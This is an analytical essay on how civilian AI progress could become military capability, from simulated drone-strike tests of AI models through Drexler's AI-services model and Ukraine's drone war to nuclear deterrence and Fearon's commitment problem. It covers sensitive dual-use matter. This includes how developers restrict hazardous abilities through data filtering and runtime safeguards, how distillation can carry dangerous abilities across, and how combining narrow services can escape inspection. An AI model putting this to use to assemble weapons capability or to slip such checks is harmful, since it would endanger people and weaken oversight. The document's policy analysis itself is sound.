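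The pattern was similar when the models wrote software to fly a route using satellite navigation. Most reached the destination when the signal was reliable, but almost none got within five metres of it when someone jammed or falsified the signal. Opus 5 got that close in about a third of flights when the signal only dropped out.

The models did worst when an opponent hid from the drone or interfered with its navigation, conditions that civilian drones rarely face. For drones, premise 1 therefore holds better for flying and seeing than for coping with an enemy. Anthropic thinks the results understate what a team could do with human help, better cameras and real test flights. But the tests were entirely simulated, and a battlefield would add difficulties the simulation left out.

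### Whether abilities rise together

If AI models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, a state that improves AI for its economy will also improve it for many military tasks, even without meaning to. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales that account for most of the differences between models' scores. They found that a single scale captured most of the variation on tests of general ability. Models that ranked higher on it also tended to know more about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking.

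The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar result with newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It found a large common factor and a smaller one that distinguished models good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the smaller factor.

Such studies rely mainly on civilian tests and knowledge questions. Anthropic compared five models on tasks closer to intelligence and military work, including working out where someone took a photo and where the writer of several social media posts lived. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters.

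| Model | Locating photos: median error | Locating writers from their posts: median error | Simulated drone strikes: hits across all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |

The same three models lead on all three tasks, as a common factor would predict, but their order changes. Mythos Preview's typical error in locating photos was about a fifth of Opus 5's, yet Opus 5 hit the vehicle about 50% more often. A foreign analyst who knew only a model's general ability could roughly estimate its military usefulness, but might choose the wrong model for a particular job. The sample is also small, with only five models, four of them from one company.

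Cyber and general software abilities also appear to be improving at similar rates. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, a non-profit research group, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general. Hacking is partly software work, so this similarity is little evidence about biology or drones. Abilities can also improve together and still be at quite different levels. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described models as near or above undergraduate level in cybersecurity and at expert level in some areas of biology.

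These correlations do not show that one ability produces another. Developers train each new model with more computing power and on more kinds of material, so scores could rise together even if the skills had little in common. Abilities that developers did not train directly provide more informative evidence. One example is Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which Anthropic reportedly did not train directly. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a model trained on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when those answers contain little about either subject.

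This evidence supports premise 1 well for cyber operations, where civilian and military skills are nearly the same, and fairly well for the software and research side of weapons work. It is weakest for the parts of war that have no civilian counterpart, such as hitting a target that is trying to evade.

### Leaving out the dangerous part

A state might still separate the two uses by building models that lack the dangerous abilities. Developers could remove hazardous material from a model's training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and compared these models with one trained on unfiltered data.

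Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats but left their performance on unrelated subjects about the same. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biological-threat material. This was much less effective on the filtered models than on models whose developers had added safeguards only after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a government laboratory that already had the relevant papers could give them to the model.

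Filtering training data should work best when a dangerous ability depends on specialised facts. If hacking ability comes from general skill with code, it is harder to see what a developer could remove to prevent it, because the material that teaches hacking also teaches the model to write and repair software. In biology, too, a filter that removed research on how viruses evade the immune system would remove material useful for vaccines.

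Filtering training data would also do little to reassure a rival that could not confirm it. The rival would have to know what the data contained and that the developer had not trained a second, unfiltered model elsewhere. Publishing the filtered model's parameters would let anyone test that model, but would not reveal whether another existed.

Commercial developers, by contrast, have mostly kept the dangerous ability in the model and restricted who can use it. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, partly because it could combine separate flaws into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards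 lifted for Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company worked with the American government to deploy Mythos 5.

When a Fable user asks about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the question to an older and less capable model. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that these controls operate while the model is running and are separate from its trained parameters. Anthropic can therefore offer the restricted abilities to more customers without training anything new. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, by August, the company had made Mythos 5 available in its security product and announced that the model would soon reach partners' defence tools. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios,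 2026) reported that OpenAI similarly planned to release Astra broadly while initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

These controls can meaningfully limit what private users do. Anthropic found a researcher who was planning risky experiments on bird flu, and its safeguards had confined that work to its weakest class of models. But the controls reassure a rival state much less, because they don't restrict the developer or a government that the developer gives fuller access.

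A foreign analyst could open an account with Fable and learn from months of testing how well it writes software or answers scientific questions, and which requests trigger the safeguards. But a refusal does not mean the underlying model lacks the ability, and the analyst could not tell from the public version who is using the unrestricted one or for what purpose.

The analyst knows only from Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5 exists and that it shares a model with Fable. A government that trained its own model could release a restricted version for business and keep the unrestricted one secret.

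## Assembling military capability from narrow AI services

Outsiders learn little about a government's aims from a model that can do almost any task. They might learn more if AI consisted of many separate systems that each did one job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI was developing this way and called the result *comprehensive AI services*.

Drexler defines a service as a system that performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document. Some services coordinate others and some develop new ones, so together they can come to cover almost everything people want done. He reasons that AI research is also a set of human tasks, such as designing and testing networks, so if AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too. Advances in AI could then help produce further advances without the single agent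 that many writers on AI risk had expected, one that rewrites its own code and pursues its own goals.

### What Drexler claims for the model

Drexler's main safety claim is that a bounded task keeps a system's behaviour bounded, however much the system knows. A translation system may need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will remove any activity that doesn't help it translate. They can also control what information each component receives, and a component cannot pass on information it never had. But Drexler calls services neutral in their potential applications, and notes that one person's service may threaten another's military security.

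Drexler expects military competition to push armed forces to let AI control fast, tactical actions such as launching defensive missiles. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategy, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also give leaders excellent options to choose from. He also argues that even enormous capabilities give a state a decisive advantage only if its rivals lack similar ones, though he grants that automated AI research could create such a gap.

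Building AI as a set of narrow services could make it easier for rival states to inspect. If a country's AI consisted of a crop-disease detector, a freight planner and a few thousand other services, its government could publish a list and let inspectors test each service against its declared purpose. That would be much easier than finding out everything a general model can do. Drexler's report partly supports this idea, since he expects abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, to be reliably absent. He also suggests that dividing complementary abilities among organisations could make those organisations more transparent to one another.

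Later developments in AI weaken this hope. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report, Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thinks the services model fits, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, but he now thinks general agents are easier to build than he had expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task.

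It matters to an inspector whether a freight planner was trained only on freight or is a general model with a set of instructions. An army could use a model trained only on freight for little else, but an operator can give a general model a different job the day after the inspection by changing its instructions.

### Four ordinary services

Suppose, however, that every service really is narrow and that every declaration is true. A state could still put together much of the software for an automated force from services with obvious civilian buyers:

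| Service | Civilian buyer | Use in an automated force |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | A rancher who counts cattle from the air | Finding vehicles |
| Route planning | A courier company | Getting drones to an area |
| Fleet coordination | A taxi company | Dividing the work among drones |
| Factory scheduling | A maker of kitchen appliances | Replacing lost drones |

The military purpose appears only when someone connects the services so that the first one's results determine where the drones go. An inspector who tests each service separately will correctly report that it does what its owner declared.

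Inspecting combinations is a much larger job. Checking 100 services one at a time takes 100 inspections, but those services form 4,950 pairs and more than 3.9 million sets of four. Nearly all of these sets are harmless, and even finding the four services in the table together would prove little, because a drone delivery company with its own factory might use them all. Its drones would differ from an army's in what they carry and where they go. AI safety researchers have likewise found that people can sometimes achieve harmful ends by combining models that are each safe on their own.

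Comprehensive AI services could make such combinations easier to build. Drexler expects some services to match tasks with suitable providers and others to develop any services that are missing. A company could use them to expand from delivering parcels to delivering medicines without hiring many engineers, and a defence ministry could use them to fill the gaps between civilian products.

### Commercial drones and civilian software in Ukraine

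The war in Ukraine is a real example of military capability assembled from civilian products, although soldiers and volunteers, rather than AI, did most of the early assembly. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies used camera drones designed for photographers to find targets and correct artillery fire. The Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended business in both countries that April, but its drones still reached the front through other buyers.

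*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a quadcopter survived about three flights on average. *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) put Ukraine's losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month. An army can sustain losses on that scale only if replacements are cheap and plentiful, and a large civilian market helps make them so.

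On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones brought near them in lorries. Footage of the attack appeared to show ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that began as a hobby project and has many civilian users. The operators reportedly controlled the drones over Russia's mobile phone networks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

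Anyone could read ArduPilot's code before the attack, which is better access than an inspector would usually get to a rival's software, yet nothing in it pointed to the operation. But the attack also took a great deal of work that no civilian supplier provided. President Zelensky said it came more than 18 months after planning began.

Bondar (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian drone developers similarly take publicly available AI models and retrain them on combat data. She reports that software that guides a drone over the last part of its flight can raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. However, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine acquired in 2024 had such AI features. The parts were widely available by then, but deploying them on a large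 scale took longer.

### What resists recombination

Services that work well separately may work badly together. If each of four services gives a usable result 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain works about 81 per cent of the time. If each is only 80 per cent reliable, the chain works about 41 per cent of the time. Engineers also have to reconcile formats, timing and different definitions of an error. This work is getting easier because commercial models can write much of the connecting software, as the weapons developers in Anthropic's misuse report found.

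Military data is harder to replace. Drexler's rule is that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and a model trained to count cattle was given no examples of camouflaged vehicles. A state at war can collect the missing examples. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. A state at peace would have to stage exercises, spy or rely on simulations, and outsiders might notice the first two.

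Even with good data, the combined system has to work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in his newsletter, that technical capability rarely translates cleanly into strategic advantage, and that systems that excel in controlled conditions often fail catastrophically against an adversary. His examples include autonomous weapons, which took unexpectedly long to develop, and small drones, which performed unexpectedly in war. To learn how well its system works against an enemy, an army has to test it, which takes time and may be visible from outside.

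Software also needs aircraft, batteries, radios and explosives before it can destroy anything, so Drexler's 2019 proposal for defence against dangerous AI relies on monitoring physical capabilities. Defenders would use surveillance to estimate the most harm an untrusted actor could do, then prepare for that much harm with a wide margin. They wouldn't need to work out what each AI service is for. The approach is less helpful when civilian industry already makes the hardware, as it does with small drones, because a country with a large drone industry would alarm its neighbours if they based their estimate on everything that industry could produce.

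A company that operates a service can also withhold it. SpaceX provided Ukraine with Starlink, its satellite internet service, but in February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. SpaceX could do this because Starlink depends on satellites that the company runs. DJI had much less control over drones it had already sold, and developers of a downloadable AI model have little control over who runs it. A company's restrictions, like the safeguards on commercial models, do little to reassure rivals of its own government.

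### Who can see the combination

A company that runs several services on its own computers keeps logs of who uses them, and these may reveal a combination that inspecting each service separately would miss. Drexler proposed something like this in 2019. He pointed out that the pattern of services a system uses can indicate what it is working on, even if nobody understands how each service works. A system that organises food production would naturally use services for preparing and delivering food, he wrote, but a request for help making neurotoxins to put in the food might trigger a warning.

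This example is easier than the case of the automated force, because one of the requests is alarming in itself. A provider of image recognition, route planning, fleet coordination and factory scheduling would have to look at the pictures and destinations to tell an army from a delivery company. It would also need to see all of the work, but a customer could buy each service from a different provider or spread the work over several accounts.

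Work divided among separate services, as in Drexler's model, is easier to trace than work done inside a single general system, because each exchange between services can leave a record. But the records belong to the provider, whose own government may be able to obtain them. An American company's logs might help Washington discover a foreign weapons team that uses the company's services. Beijing would learn nothing from those logs about how the American armed forces use the same services unless the company or the government shared them.

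Sharing the logs would expose civilian customers' designs, suppliers and production plans, as well as military secrets. This is the trade-off between detection and disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe. To address it, Drexler proposes *structured transparency*, arrangements that would let rivals verify agreed facts about each other's weapons without seeing sensitive details. He expects it to become practical only after AI makes it possible to develop provably secure software quickly, because the verification would depend on software both sides could trust.

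Monitoring chips directly might reveal some work that never passes through a commercial provider, but only on chips that outsiders can monitor. If an army copied all four services onto its own undeclared machines, only the army would have the logs.

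## The distance from a general AI model to a fielded force

The *conversion gap* is the time, money and work needed to turn a general AI model into a capability that armed forces can use. An army that has copied a capable model onto its own machines still has to close this gap before it has a new weapon. Premise 2 is that the gap is small enough to matter. If it is large, a strong civilian AI industry poses no immediate military threat.

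### The steps in between

To use a model that can describe photographs and suggest plans for finding and striking vehicles, an army needs examples of what its own sensors record, such as infrared video and radar returns. It may already have this data, but scattered across units and agencies that do not share it. In January 2026 the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. He ordered every part of the department to deliver a catalogue of its data within 30 days, and anyone who refused a request for data from its AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. He would hardly have needed to give such an order if developers could easily get the data.

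The model also has to run on secure networks, and American forces need a formal authorisation to operate it there. Hegseth listed these authorisations among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the department provides access only through the cloud, so troops cannot build its models into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI for places with poor communications, but it is at an early stage.

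Engineers then have to connect the model to cameras, radios and launchers that are often much older. They have to test the result against people trying to deceive it. Factories have to produce aircraft, motors and explosives. Crews need to learn when to trust the system, and commanders need tactics that use it. Someone also has to decide who may approve a strike that a machine has recommended. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, thinks most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted operational use.

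Many of these steps can overlap, so the total time depends on the slowest of them. The same advance in AI could therefore halve the conversion gap in one country and leave it unchanged in another. Suppose that data, software and testing take 18 months and a new drone factory takes 36. If AI halves that first period, a country that already has the factory would wait nine months instead of 18, while a country that has to build one would still wait 36.

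### Why the gap may be wide

Political scientists who study military innovation have long found that buying a technology is only part of adopting it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that an armed force needs the money to acquire an innovation and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A rich state with rigid armed forces might therefore gain little from a technology it could easily afford.

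It is less clear how demanding AI is on either count. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI with enabling technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine rather than with a particular weapon. He thought it might spread quickly between armed forces if military algorithms stayed close to commercial ones. But he also thought the most important military uses might come from purely military research, or that computing costs might exclude all but the richest countries.

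Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, doubt that a general-purpose technology spreads quickly, and support their view with a history of military electrification. They traced two innovations, each in a service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late:

| Innovation | First military version | First use in war | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
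| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War | 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914 |
| Electrically powered guns in armies | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and even the British navy, an early adopter, took another 26 years to build a patchy global radio network. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

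A strong civilian industry also mattered. The Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Yet at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans had access to its marching orders. Ding and Dafoe attribute this failure largely to Russia's weak electrical industry. As a check, they compared submarines, which depend less on a broad industrial base, and found Russia much closer to Britain. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, though one comparison is not enough to rule it out.

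Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and calculate that if it follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The estimate is based on a single technology, and some of the delays in the table have other explanations. Air forces could not have adopted radio in 1888 because there were no aeroplanes. The army's late date for electric guns comes from counting a type of machine gun developed in the 1950s. Ding and Dafoe note some evidence that new technologies now bring benefits sooner. A worried neighbouring state also has reason to care about the first effective use, which usually comes well before widespread adoption.

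The hardware around the AI may take the longest to develop. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) contrast Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with modern China, which was struggling to match American jet fighters. They attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons. For example, they note in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Their argument is about copying another country's weapons, so it applies only indirectly to a state that converts its own AI. But it suggests that a country could match a rival's models within months and still be years behind in the aircraft that would use them.

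### Data and judgement

Even with good hardware, armed forces may lack what AI needs to be useful. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) break a decision into data, prediction (filling in missing information), judgement (deciding which outcomes are valuable) and action. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the demand for data, judgement and action, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

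Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Intelligence and planning also have plenty of data, but the judgements are difficult, so people and machines have to work together. Targeting can have a clear goal but poor data, in which case a machine may identify the wrong target with high confidence and attack it. Goldfarb and Lindsay leave strategy and command mainly to people. An enemy can also make automation harder by corrupting the data or changing tactics so that old data no longer apply.

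They wrote before language models could draft a plan or compare options, and they treated AI as a tool for statistical prediction. They reserved some work for human judgement that current models can help with. Their point about data has held up better. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, the software did worst when the target hid or someone jammed the navigation signal.

Their argument is also about using AI well, and a government willing to accept more mistakes could field it earlier. Hegseth makes this choice openly in his strategy, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The gap between a general model and a fielded force therefore depends partly on policy, and a rival may not know how many errors another government will tolerate.

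### A trial at the laboratory bench

Biology offers an unusually direct test of whether AI's knowledge turns into practical results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks they worked without instructors on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

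The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial could not rule out that AI helped. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent), although chance could explain that difference. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks.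 Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is good evidence that answering questions about laboratory work differs from doing it. It is weaker evidence about states, because a government programme would employ trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The participants also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and did not test the acquisition of materials, so the trial omitted some obstacles a real project would face.

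### Why the gap may be narrowing

Hegseth's strategy aims to shorten nearly every step. He created seven "pace-setting projects", including one for drone swarms and other new ways of fighting, one for AI agents that help manage battles, and one to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each had to give a first demonstration to its intended users within six months. He told the department's AI office to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A monthly board can waive any testing, contracting or security rule that the law does not require.

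These are targets, and the departments that must meet them also face other demands. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney sets the 30-day goal beside binding requirements that Congress included in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not follow the announcement. "Deployed" can also mean very different things. A new chatbot could reach the department's three million staff in 30 days without changing what any missile can do.

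Recent wars provide stronger evidence than the plan. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies said that combatants had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. One such system is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video and later expanded to combine many kinds of intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, was helping to find and rank targets in the war against Iran.

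Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and neither report shows how much the model improved the outcome. They do show that a general model can be much easier to field once a military has built the system around it. It took years to build Maven, connect it to sensors and train people to use it. Adding a language model was a much smaller job because Maven already had the data, networks and users. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, similarly distinguishes between AI for intelligence and planning, which is already in operational use, and AI for troops at the front, which is a harder problem.

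Commanders may also lose their lead in models while they are still converting them for military use. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that foreign developers can train their own models on the answers of American ones and catch up before the Pentagon has finished integrating the originals. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that the best open Chinese models are three to seven months behind. If integration takes two years, a lead of that size counts for little, and a state may gain more by converting models faster than by inventing them first.

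### How much warning each field gives

Warning time, the time other states have to react, is the time a rival takes to convert a model into a usable force minus the time an observer takes to detect that conversion has begun. If conversion takes 24 months and a neighbour notices after six, the neighbour has 18 months of warning. If conversion takes one month and detection takes three, the neighbour has no warning, because the force has already been ready for two months when the neighbour notices.

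When a state shortens the time it needs to turn a general AI model into a fielded force, its neighbours' warning time falls by a larger proportion unless they also detect the conversion sooner. If conversion time drops from 24 months to 12 and detection still takes six, warning falls from 18 months to six, a loss of two-thirds. A neighbour that needs a year to build a defence would have enough time in the first case but not in the second. Detection may also take longer, because quick conversion leaves outsiders less to see.

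The gap varies a great deal between fields. The times below are rough judgements from the cases above and from the usual pace of weapons programmes, and nobody has measured them systematically:

| Field | Main work that remains | Likely conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Choosing targets, getting access, avoiding detection | Weeks to months |
| Intelligence and planning | Data, secure networks, staff training | Months with a system like Maven in place, years without one |
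| Small drones | Combat data, tests against jamming, mass production | Months to years, and less in wartime |
| Ships and long-range missiles | Design, trials, factories, crews | Years |

Cyber operations need the least conversion because the working code a model produces is already the weapon. By August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, America's National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos for both defence and attack, and using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so experimental military use began within about four months. The agency already had skilled hackers, secure computers and a list of targets, and it was still finding out whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

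Ships and missiles are at the other extreme. AI might speed up their design, but shipyards still have to build hulls, and engineers still have to test-fire missiles. Other states can often watch both. Premise 2 fails in its simple form for these weapons because the conversion is slow, expensive and fairly visible.

A government can also do the slow work early, building the drones, connecting the networks and training the crews while its models are still mediocre, and then install a better model when one arrives. Conversion would then take weeks from the new model's release. An observer who wants warning would do better to watch those preparations than the model, although a state that only wants to modernise its defences would make many of them too.

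### What it would take to be decisive

A short distance from model to fielded force is more alarming if that force would give its holder a *decisive capability*, a military advantage large enough to impose its will on a major rival despite that rival's existing forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that sole possession of superintelligence could bring such an advantage. They think it could speed up military innovation in general and might undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage a project that seems close to success rather than wait to see how its owner uses it.

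The main reason to doubt this claim is that nuclear retaliation is very hard to prevent. In the 2025 Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that AI is unlikely to give a state enough confidence to attack a nuclear power. The attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy them almost at once, and intercept whatever survived.

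To stop every warhead in a large nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 98 per cent chance of stopping each one, whether by destroying it before launch or by shooting it down. On average four warheads get through, and the chance that none does is less than 2 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one. It would also have to trust that figure without ever having tried the whole operation.

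Even if an AI system designed an excellent interceptor in a day, a country would still have to produce large numbers of them, and an adversary could respond to the new factories by building more missiles or decoys. In the RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn describe experts who expected adversaries to mislead or sabotage AI systems that tracked their weapons. Better tracking might then lead to better deception, with no lasting advantage for either side.

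But the calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. A single flaw in the network that carries launch orders might disable many of them together. This is the most troubling possibility for premise 2, because cyber operations need little conversion and are hard to see from outside. But an attacker could not fully test such a flaw without risking its discovery, and the defender might have backup procedures that do not use the network. The attacker would need far more confidence in the flaw to risk its country's survival on it than to use it to steal documents.

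Specialists have not settled whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. The expert papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider both possibilities. Governments might act before anyone knows the answer. Geist and Lohn point out that AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if it worked poorly, so long as an adversary believed it worked.

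An advantage can also matter a great deal without being decisive in this sense. The threat of nuclear retaliation does little to protect a state that has no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally, and it may not deter cyberattacks or a limited war over a border. The limits on production may not last, because AI that greatly enlarged a country's industry would shorten the slowest step in making ships, missiles and interceptors.

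## When a rival's economic growth is itself the threat

If inspectors could prove that every data centre in a country worked only on medicine and manufacturing, premises 3 and 4 would be false. But the country would still be getting richer, and its neighbours might fear what a later government could do with the wealth.

### Latent power

The political scientist John Mearsheimer separates a state's current armed forces from its *latent power*, the resources it could use to build more. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he identifies wealth and population as the main resources. He focuses on *mobilisable wealth*, the part of a country's wealth that its government can spend on defence. Britain and Russia had similar total output for much of the century before 1914, but Russian peasants consumed much of what they produced, so Russia had far less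 to spare for its army.

Mearsheimer argues that states watch each other's latent power closely. American leaders in the Cold War worried about Soviet economic growth and were alarmed by Soviet scientific achievements such as the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite. In 2001 he wrote that the United States was increasingly worried about China because of its huge population and rapidly modernising economy, even though its armed forces were still relatively weak.

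He measures latent power by wealth alone because he assumes only a large population can produce great wealth. But if AI and robots did most of the work, a small country might become rich enough to worry a large one.

### Why known good intentions may not reassure

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains how a state could fear a rival's growth even if it knew the rival's motives perfectly. A rising state has a *commitment problem* because it cannot bind itself not to use its future strength in later bargaining.

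Suppose a rising state and its neighbour divide the income from disputed trade routes, and a war would cost the neighbour the equivalent of 20 per cent of that income every year. In Fearon's model, the rising state demands the largest share its neighbour would give up rather than fight. This share equals the rising state's chance of winning plus the neighbour's cost of fighting. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, the rising state can demand 60 per cent of the income. If growth raises its chance to 70 per cent, it can demand 90 per cent. The neighbour's share falls from 40 per cent to 10 without a war or any change in either side's aims.

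The rising state could promise to stay at 60 per cent, and might mean it. But once it was stronger it would gain by asking for more, and no court could stop it. Jervis worried about successors with different aims, whereas Fearon's problem arises even if the same leaders stay in office and want the same things. Fearon also stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it is never invaded. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, for instance, the United States had no reason to expect an Iraqi invasion, but a state that dominated the Gulf's oil could have raised the price, whatever its leader intended.

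A rising state's good behaviour provides little reassurance. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that standard models such as Fearon's predict that rising states will avoid war, because peace lets them grow stronger. Germany and Japan before the Second World War are exceptions, which the paper sets out to explain. Where the prediction holds, a state that plans to dominate its neighbours later has the same reason to keep the peace now as a state that only wants to prosper.

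### Britain and Germany

Between 1880 and 1913 Germany overtook Britain in manufacturing and built the world's second-largest navy. The manufacturing figures below are estimates by Paul Bairoch (1982), and the naval figures come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

| | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 1900 | 1913 | Warship tonnage, 1880 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
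| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% | 650,000 | 2,714,000 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% | 88,000 | 1,305,000 |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% | 169,000 | 985,000 |
| Russia | 7.6% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 200,000 | 679,000 |

Germany's fleet grew from about a seventh of Britain's tonnage to nearly half. British officials disagreed about what Germany's rise meant, although the established interpretation, as the historian Rose summarises it, is that the fleet's growth left Britain no choice but to react.

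Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, offered two explanations of German policy in his *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907). Germany might be deliberately seeking dominance in Europe and at sea, or it might only want to expand its trade, culture and influence peacefully, leaving open whether it would one day gain more political control abroad.

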